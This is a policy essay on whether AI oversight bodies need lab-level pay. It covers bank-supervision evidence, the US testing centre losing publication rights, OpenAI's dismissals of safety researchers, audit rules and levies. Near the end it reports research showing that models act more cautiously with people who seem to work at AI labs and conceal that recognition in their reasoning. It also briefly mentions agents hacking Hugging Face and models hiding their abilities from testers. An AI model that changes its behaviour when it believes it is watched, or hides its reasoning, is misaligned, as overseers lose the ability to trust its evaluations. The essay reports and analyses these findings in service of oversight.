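Two studies of smaller differences in supervision fit the same pattern. When regulators close a field office, nearby banks take on more debt relative to their capital, especially if the closure means a longer drive for supervisors (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017)). *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser) examines large banks that get more attention from supervisors because they are among the biggest in their Federal Reserve district. It reports that these banks made less risky loans than similar banks elsewhere and were just as profitable. However, Kandrac and Schlusche mention earlier research that found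 no link between the number of examiners and how lenient a regulator was.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, and it put much of this money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. On March 9, 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion.

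Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) supervisors were short of staff while the bank was growing. About three examiners worked on SVB full time, and they had little experience of large, complicated banks, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The last column below shows supervisors' hours divided by the bank's assets.

| Year | SVB's assets | Supervisors' hours | Hours per $1 billion |
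| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Almost $70 billion | 7,919 | About 113 |
| 2020 | Over $100 billion | 6,872 | Under 69 |
| 2022 | $217 billion in March | 24,719 | About 114 |

A planning model designed for small banks made this worse by recommending only 50 hours a year on liquidity, the bank's ability to pay customers who want to withdraw their money.

By 2022 a larger team had taken over, and it found serious faults in SVB's board, risk management and internal audit. The bank ended the year with 31 unresolved supervisory findings. In February 2023, staff told the Fed's governors that the bank's unrealised losses had reached 110% of its capital the previous autumn.

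The supervisors still didn't act in time. In late 2021 they considered a lower rating for the bank's governance but decided they needed more evidence, partly because an earlier team had just rated the bank satisfactory. They downgraded the bank in August 2022 and began drafting an agreement committing it to improvements. The agreement was still a draft when the bank failed seven months later. In its own review, the Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that supervisors had not done enough about the weaknesses they found.

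Investigators disagree about the cause. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure since 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the inspector general was more critical of the supervisors and did not blame this change in culture. A witness told the House Oversight Committee in 2023 that examiners already had considerable powers but had lost sight of basic financial risks.

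Higher salaries might have brought in people with large-bank experience sooner, but the Fed already set its own pay, and a raise would not have clarified how much proof supervisors needed. Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, is stronger evidence for spending more on staff. According to JD Supra, the FDIC could not fill the team that examined the bank because New York had long been short of examiners. By then, the FDIC had been free to set its own salaries for more than 30 years.

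An agency's leaders can also change how much it enforces without changing pay. The SEC brought 92 enforcement actions in the first half of its 2026 fiscal year, down from 312 a year earlier. Brattle's *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026) links the fall to new leadership, low staffing and a long government shutdown.

### What carries over to AI

The finding that booms draw skilled people out of regulation almost certainly applies to AI, since lab pay has risen much faster than public pay. A sudden loss of staff would probably do as much damage at AISI or the EU AI Office as it did in Little Rock. A small team could lose most of its knowledge of how to test for a particular danger if a few people resigned, and trainees could not replace that knowledge quickly.

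The evidence that strictness helps a regulator's career is harder to apply to AI testing. SEC lawyers usually leave for law firms, which profit when the SEC is a formidable opponent. An AI tester's most likely private employer is one of the few labs whose models the tester has examined, and a lab may not want to hire the person who delayed its last release. But labs also need good testers, and someone who finds a flaw that everyone else missed has shown skill.

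AI specialists at the US testing centre would face limits on later jobs if the government used its most generous pay arrangements. The salary threshold in the federal rule was about $195,200 in 2025, so the rule would cover somebody on critical-position pay of $250,600. They could join a lab but generally could not represent it before their former agency for a year. This would reduce one conflict of interest but make the job slightly less attractive to people who plan to return to industry.

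The benefits of closer bank supervision depend heavily on supervisors' legal powers. Thrifts had to let supervisors in, and supervisors could demand changes from the board. Bank examiners also see internal reports and meet managers throughout the year, so an additional examiner can start work at once. The closest equivalent in AI is the EU AI Office, which has enforcement powers. AISI and METR rely largely on access that the labs agree to give. Doubling their staff would help them use that access better, but it would not give them the power to inspect a model that a lab withheld or to block its release.

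Outcomes are also much harder to measure in AI. Kandrac and Schlusche could study hundreds of similar thrifts, many of which failed, and regulators had recorded what each failure cost. There are only a few frontier labs, and the disasters their overseers most want to prevent have not happened. A government that raises its AI testers' pay could measure their turnover and how many serious flaws they find, but it might never know whether the raise prevented a catastrophe.

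Silicon Valley Bank's failure suggests a cheaper improvement for any AI regulator with legal powers. The regulator could decide before testing which results would require a lab to delay a release, and how quickly the regulator itself must respond. Its staff could then avoid the kind of debate that the Fed's supervisors had for months over whether they had enough proof.

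## Does independent oversight of AI require pay parity with the labs?

Independent oversight of AI probably doesn't require matching the labs' total compensation, but it does need a small number of people whom the labs would also hire, and recruiting them probably takes close to a lab's base salary. Two of the biggest setbacks for American oversight in 2026, however, had little to do with pay. The government's testing centre stopped publishing its results, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom says it was over how he communicated with METR.

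### How much lab-level expertise does the work need?

Whether independent oversight requires pay parity depends on the task. Working out whether a new model is hiding its abilities from testers requires knowing how such models learn, and there is no established method to follow. An experienced auditor from banking or aviation can check whether a company ran the tests it promised to run, because that requires reading records closely and asking awkward questions.

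*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports a more demanding view from Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He thinks an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. This needn't mean matching a lab's headcount. If the labs have 20 kinds of technical role, 20 specialists could in principle cover all of them, one lab at a time.

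*The Auditor*, a post on the blog thesythesis.ai, goes further and argues that every qualified examiner either came from a lab or could work at one. This claim is too strong for oversight as a whole. The biologists who judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen mostly come from outside the labs, and Chiodo works at a university. But the claim is roughly right about people who study how a frontier model changes during training, since hardly anyone outside the labs has trained one.

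Suppose an American oversight body has 60 staff. Ten do research that requires experience of frontier models, 25 are engineers who build and run tests, and 25 are lawyers, auditors and administrators. The 35 technical staff all earn $197,200, the ordinary ceiling on federal pay. The table shows the yearly cost of raising their pay to a lab's base salary of $430,000, or to $1.23 million, which includes shares at Anthropic's average.

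| Who gets the raise | Lab base salary | Lab total compensation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 10 specialists | $2.3 million | $10.3 million |
| All 35 technical staff | $8.1 million | $36.1 million |

The US testing centre is allocated $10 million a year. It might barely be able to afford $2.3 million for ten specialists, but $36.1 million is more than three times what it gets in a year.

### Should the specialists earn as much as at a lab?

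METR comes closest to matching the labs' pay, though only in base salary. The case for parity is strongest for work such as recognising a new kind of deception in a model, where two average testers can't replace one excellent one. Well-paid testers also have less to gain from pleasing a lab that might hire them later.

Matching lab pay for the ten specialists, shares included, would cost little compared with the possible harm. The $10.3 million a year would be worth spending if it cut the yearly chance of a $20 billion disaster by about 0.05 percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would cut the risk that much.

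There are good objections to this. Anthropic spends $10.3 million on its employees in about 13 hours, so the labs could easily raise their offers again. METR also still can't find enough people. A public salary of $1.23 million would be nearly twice what the chair of the American audit regulator earned before its board halved that salary.

In 2002 the SEC argued instead that a regulator should not pay as much as private firms. Singapore's 40% discount for ministers and Lightcone's 30% discount for its staff rest on a similar idea, that people will accept less pay for work they value. If AI researchers resembled Stern's biologists, who gave up about a quarter of their pay, an American lab researcher on $430,000 would move for about $322,500 and a London one for about $249,000, as before.

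Both figures are nearly 30% above the most that each government now pays such people, which is $250,600 in a few exceptional American posts and $194,000 at AISI, including its technical allowance. So even the argument for paying less than the labs implies a substantial raise. The main weakness of that argument is that Stern's biologists were comparing salaries, and a researcher who would accept a 25% cut in salary may still refuse to give up $1 million in unvested shares. AISI has nonetheless hired more than 100 technical staff on its current pay, which suggests that some good candidates will accept a much bigger cut than the biologists did.

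### Powers, access and computing before pay

Others would start with an oversight body's access and powers. Gyges, for example, objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, made a similar complaint about the labs' voluntary reporting when interviewed for *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). He welcomed the reporting but thought the companies' goodwill was not enough to base it on.

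Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, founded the nonprofit AVERI to set standards for AI audits. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, outside auditors usually get only the public version of a model and rarely see its training data, code or documentation. Paying auditors more wouldn't give them that access. Farley and Lansang (2025) want governments to require audits by professional auditors who follow set standards under public supervision, much as governments already do for company accounts.

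The order matters because better staff help more once an evaluator has good access. A hypothetical evaluator that saw the evidence of a dangerous flaw 30% of the time, recognised the danger in 60% of those cases, and got the company to act on half of its warnings would stop 9% of such flaws (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5). Better staff who recognised the danger 80% of the time would raise that to 12%, while doubling the existing staff's access would raise it to 18%. But if the evaluator already saw the evidence 90% of the time, the better staff would raise its success rate from 27% to 36%, a gain of nine percentage points instead of three.

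Legal powers are also wasted without people to use them. Thrifts in the Little Rock district took more risks after their examiners left, although the law hadn't changed, and the EU AI Office gained its enforcement powers while it was still struggling to hire. Legislation can also take years, whereas a government can raise an allowance in its next budget. Computing is the easiest of the missing resources to buy, but METR relies on free AI from the companies it evaluates, and they could withdraw that too.

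### Who controls the US testing centre?

The US testing centre lost much of its public role in 2026 without any change in its pay. An executive order of June 2 directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. It let the director of one of those agencies, the National Security Agency, decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Later that month, after reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to allow publication where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He wrote that the findings help outside researchers and had revealed security weaknesses in Chinese models.

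The centre stopped publishing its research altogether, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Secrecy is sometimes sensible, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals, but that risk only justifies removing the dangerous details from a report.

The centre's independence weakened in other ways. In October, The Information reported, according to Reuters, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

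Critics fear that officials close to the president could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the change told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and the centre could use a bigger budget to run better tests while the public learns less about the results.

The centre also lacks a permanent director. A Commerce official told Axios that its last director, Chris Fall, was only ever a temporary choice. Since Fall resigned, the director of NIST has run the centre in addition to his main job.

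Paying as much as a lab would solve none of these problems, but the problems may raise the salaries the centre has to offer. Stern's biologists accepted lower pay for the freedom to publish. A centre that stops its staff from publishing loses one of its best ways to compete with a lab, and might have to offer the full $430,000 to someone who would otherwise have come for $322,500. Congress could help by requiring the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time, with dangerous details removed. The White House could still replace the director, but it would be harder to suppress a particular result.

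### OpenAI's dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company described a "breach of trust" and said its investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

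The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate how its agents hacked Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported that they sent the letter to OpenAI's leadership and then posted it publicly.

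Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether OpenAI was enforcing a reasonable rule or punishing people for being too open. A company needs to protect its secrets, even from an evaluator it has invited in. But the case could harm METR's work either way. Chiodo told Krywko that a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. If OpenAI's staff now think a badly judged message to METR could get them fired, they will probably say less.

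The lab's pay matters here because it can discourage employees from talking freely to evaluators. The researcher in the earlier example would normally lose all $1.25 million in unvested shares if dismissed, and a raise for METR's staff would not make that researcher talk more freely. A written agreement on what employees may tell an evaluator would help, especially if it protected the shares of employees who followed it.

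The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choices but argued that the assessors did not get the same access as employees, as Sam Altman had promised in September. OpenAI had found capable assessors, so the remaining dispute was about their access.

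### What the new audit rules require

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, which sets a deadline for part of an accord they signed at the White House in September. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company must also form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the same date. By January 31, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

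All of this is voluntary, and the audits themselves have no deadline. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and keep its promise even if the audit took two years.

The accord also leaves the companies to decide who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define the necessary qualifications, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could commission a thorough investigation, with another paying a firm to approve controls that the same firm had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter standards, but she is right that the accord leaves these terms undefined.

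From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York, which also have frontier AI laws, don't require one.

| | White House accord | Illinois law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force | Voluntary | Legal duty |
| First deadline | Hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 | Yearly audits from January 1, 2028 |
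| Auditor's skills | Undefined | Demonstrated competence in frontier model safety |
| Conflicts of interest | Undefined | No financial interest on either side, apart from the fee |
| Auditor's fee | No common rule | May not depend on the result |

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* sets out the rules on competence and financial interests. The auditor also gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents the company publishes with redactions, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The company must then post a summary and a redacted report and send them to state officials within 30 days, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

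An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law and followed its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. The limited scope makes the work easier to staff, because much of it is checking records and internal controls.

### Who will staff the auditors?

The accounting and cybersecurity firms have thousands of people who know how to run an audit, but few who have studied frontier models. METR and Apollo Research have that expertise but few experienced auditors. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives also think existing safety groups are too close to the labs. Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients, but its head of AI, Eric Syphard, said many evaluations focus on performance and neglect things like how often a model writes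 insecure code.

Desai thinks audits need both kinds of expertise, which suggests using mixed teams. Suppose the Illinois law covers eight companies and each audit takes ten specialists three months. Twenty specialists could do all the audits if they were spread evenly over the year, but it would take 80 if every company wanted its audit at the same time. The law starts applying on the same date to every company that already qualifies, so there could well be a rush. The state could ease it by staggering the first deadlines.

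Oversight under the Great American AI Act, a federal draft bill from June 2026, would need more people. According to thesythesis.ai, licensed auditors would examine each lab twice a year, and the programme would get $100 million a year. That would pay about 80 specialists $1.23 million each, leaving little for anything else.

### Can an auditor match lab pay and stay independent?

Under the Illinois law, as under most audit rules, the company chooses and pays its auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, describes the fee as the only financial tie the bill allows between them.

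An auditor paid this way could afford lab wages. Ten specialists earning $1.23 million a year each would cost about $3.1 million for three months. Doubling that to cover other costs and profit gives a fee of $6.2 million, which is what Anthropic spends on its employees in eight hours. A private audit firm can also give its staff shares, which METR can't, and those shares would become more valuable if more governments required audits.

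An audit firm paid by the labs would depend on the companies it judges. If it had six clients of equal size, losing one would cost it a sixth of its income. A big accounting firm could more easily withstand the loss of an audit fee, but it might want to sell the same lab much more profitable consulting work. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many such services to the listed companies they audit. It also made audit partners rotate off a client after five years and put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor. AI audit rules could copy all three measures.

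Taking the choice of auditor away from the company would go further, and good experimental evidence supports it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

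Random rechecks would be harder for AI because a model's danger is much harder to measure than smoke. But a state could still collect the fees and assign the auditors. It could then set the fees high enough to pay for lab-level specialists without letting any lab fire them.

An audit firm that hired someone from Anthropic would also have to decide whether that person's shares broke the ban on financial interests. The lock-up on those shares should be over by 2028, so the firm could reasonably require its auditors to sell them.

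### Borrowing people from labs and universities

A secondment is a temporary posting to another organisation, usually without a change of employer. It is the quickest way for a government to get someone who knows a lab's current models, and the lab may pay for it. The US programme for temporary assignments excludes private companies, but British departments can borrow staff from them.

Secondments from labs make oversight much less independent. A researcher with a $2 million share grant that vests over four years would gain $1 million in shares during a two-year secondment, and would then return to a manager at the lab. Keeping the researcher away from their own employer's models wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because a harsh report on a competitor could also benefit that employer. Secondments are better suited to work that doesn't involve judging particular companies, such as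 teaching government staff how to run large experiments.

Anthropic's plan to place METR's staff inside the company could weaken their independence. The evaluators keep their own employer but share offices and a social life with the people they assess. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating evaluators between labs every year or so would reduce the risk, but they would have to learn a new company's systems each time.

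Part-time panels let a regulator consult people who wouldn't take a full-time government job. The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who can alert the AI Office to serious risks from general-purpose models. If each member gave 20 days a year, the panel would do as much work as five full-time staff. That would be enough to help the office choose what to investigate, but not to carry out many investigations. The experts must be independent of AI companies, which excludes many of the people who know the newest models best.

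### Levies and shared evaluators

A levy on developers would fund public oversight, just as fees on banks fund bank supervisors. The EU already charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. That formula would work badly for AI, because a lab that made a loss might pay nothing. The bill that the Illinois Senate passed in May 2026 required covered developers to pay fees, according to the compliance site Tech Jack Solutions.

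A levy on labs' pay bills would be more useful. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employees in the third quarter of 2026, or $6.8 billion a year at that rate. About 1.2% of that would cover the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress thinks the US testing centre needs for its full list of tasks. The levy would also bring in more whenever the labs raised their pay, so the centre could afford to raise its own pay too.

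Levies threaten independence much less than audit fees do, if the law sets the rate and no lab can withhold its share. Labs would still lobby for a lower rate, and the centre, like the SEC, might need Congress's permission to spend the money.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a shared organisation to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea, using the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. FINRA is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, charges them fees and sets its own salaries.

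A shared evaluator would use scarce specialists efficiently, since one team could test every lab's models with the same methods. Each lab would want it to be strict with the others, but they would all benefit from standards that were easy to meet. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, works under the SEC, which approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. A shared AI evaluator would also need a public authority above it, with enough expertise to notice when the standards were too low, so the government would need fewer specialists but still some.

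### Can AI do some of the evaluators' work?

AI agents can already read test records and write evaluation software, which could let a small team do the work of a larger one. When OpenAI used agents to monitor training runs, they succeeded at 79% of their tasks. If agents did half the work of the 25 engineers in the earlier example, the body could do without 12 of them. At $197,200 each, that would free about $2.4 million a year, enough to give all ten specialists a lab's base salary.

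But the best agents come from the labs under evaluation. A model that helps assess its own successor might share the faults it is supposed to find, and the lab could change the model or restrict access to it. Evaluators can reduce both risks by using models from several developers, including some they run on their own computers.

Some evidence also suggests that models change their behaviour according to who seems to be asking. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. Krywko reports that the models were more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI labs. The effects were small on average, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user. An automated test could miss this, so evaluators would still need specialists who know how to look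 for it.

### Officials who join AI companies

Oversight bodies also lose people to the companies they watch. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US testing centre, left government in early 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards. While she was director, the centre signed agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Rishi Sunak, who set up AISI when he was Britain's prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025 and said he would give the pay to charity. Paul Christiano, who used to head AI safety at the US centre, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in 2026.

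Christiano's case shows how closely connected people in this field are. According to Curi, he is married to one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack. A METR spokesperson said he joined the board after the investigation ended. METR takes no money from the labs, so a rule about funding would not have covered this connection, but a public register of evaluators' close family ties to AI companies would have.

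*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) lists former officials who moved into AI jobs and is kept for the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. Such lists help identify conflicts of interest, but they can't show how many officials turned down these jobs, or whether those who moved had favoured their future employers while in government. Research on financial regulators has found evidence both for and against such favouritism.

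American law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they worked on personally and substantially. It doesn't generally stop them from joining the company and advising it behind the scenes. A stricter rule could make testers wait six months before working for any lab whose models they had evaluated. There are only a few frontier labs, so a tester who had evaluated all of them would go half a year without their most likely source of income. To avoid putting off recruits, the government could keep paying testers while they waited, which would cost $98,600 for someone on the federal pay ceiling.
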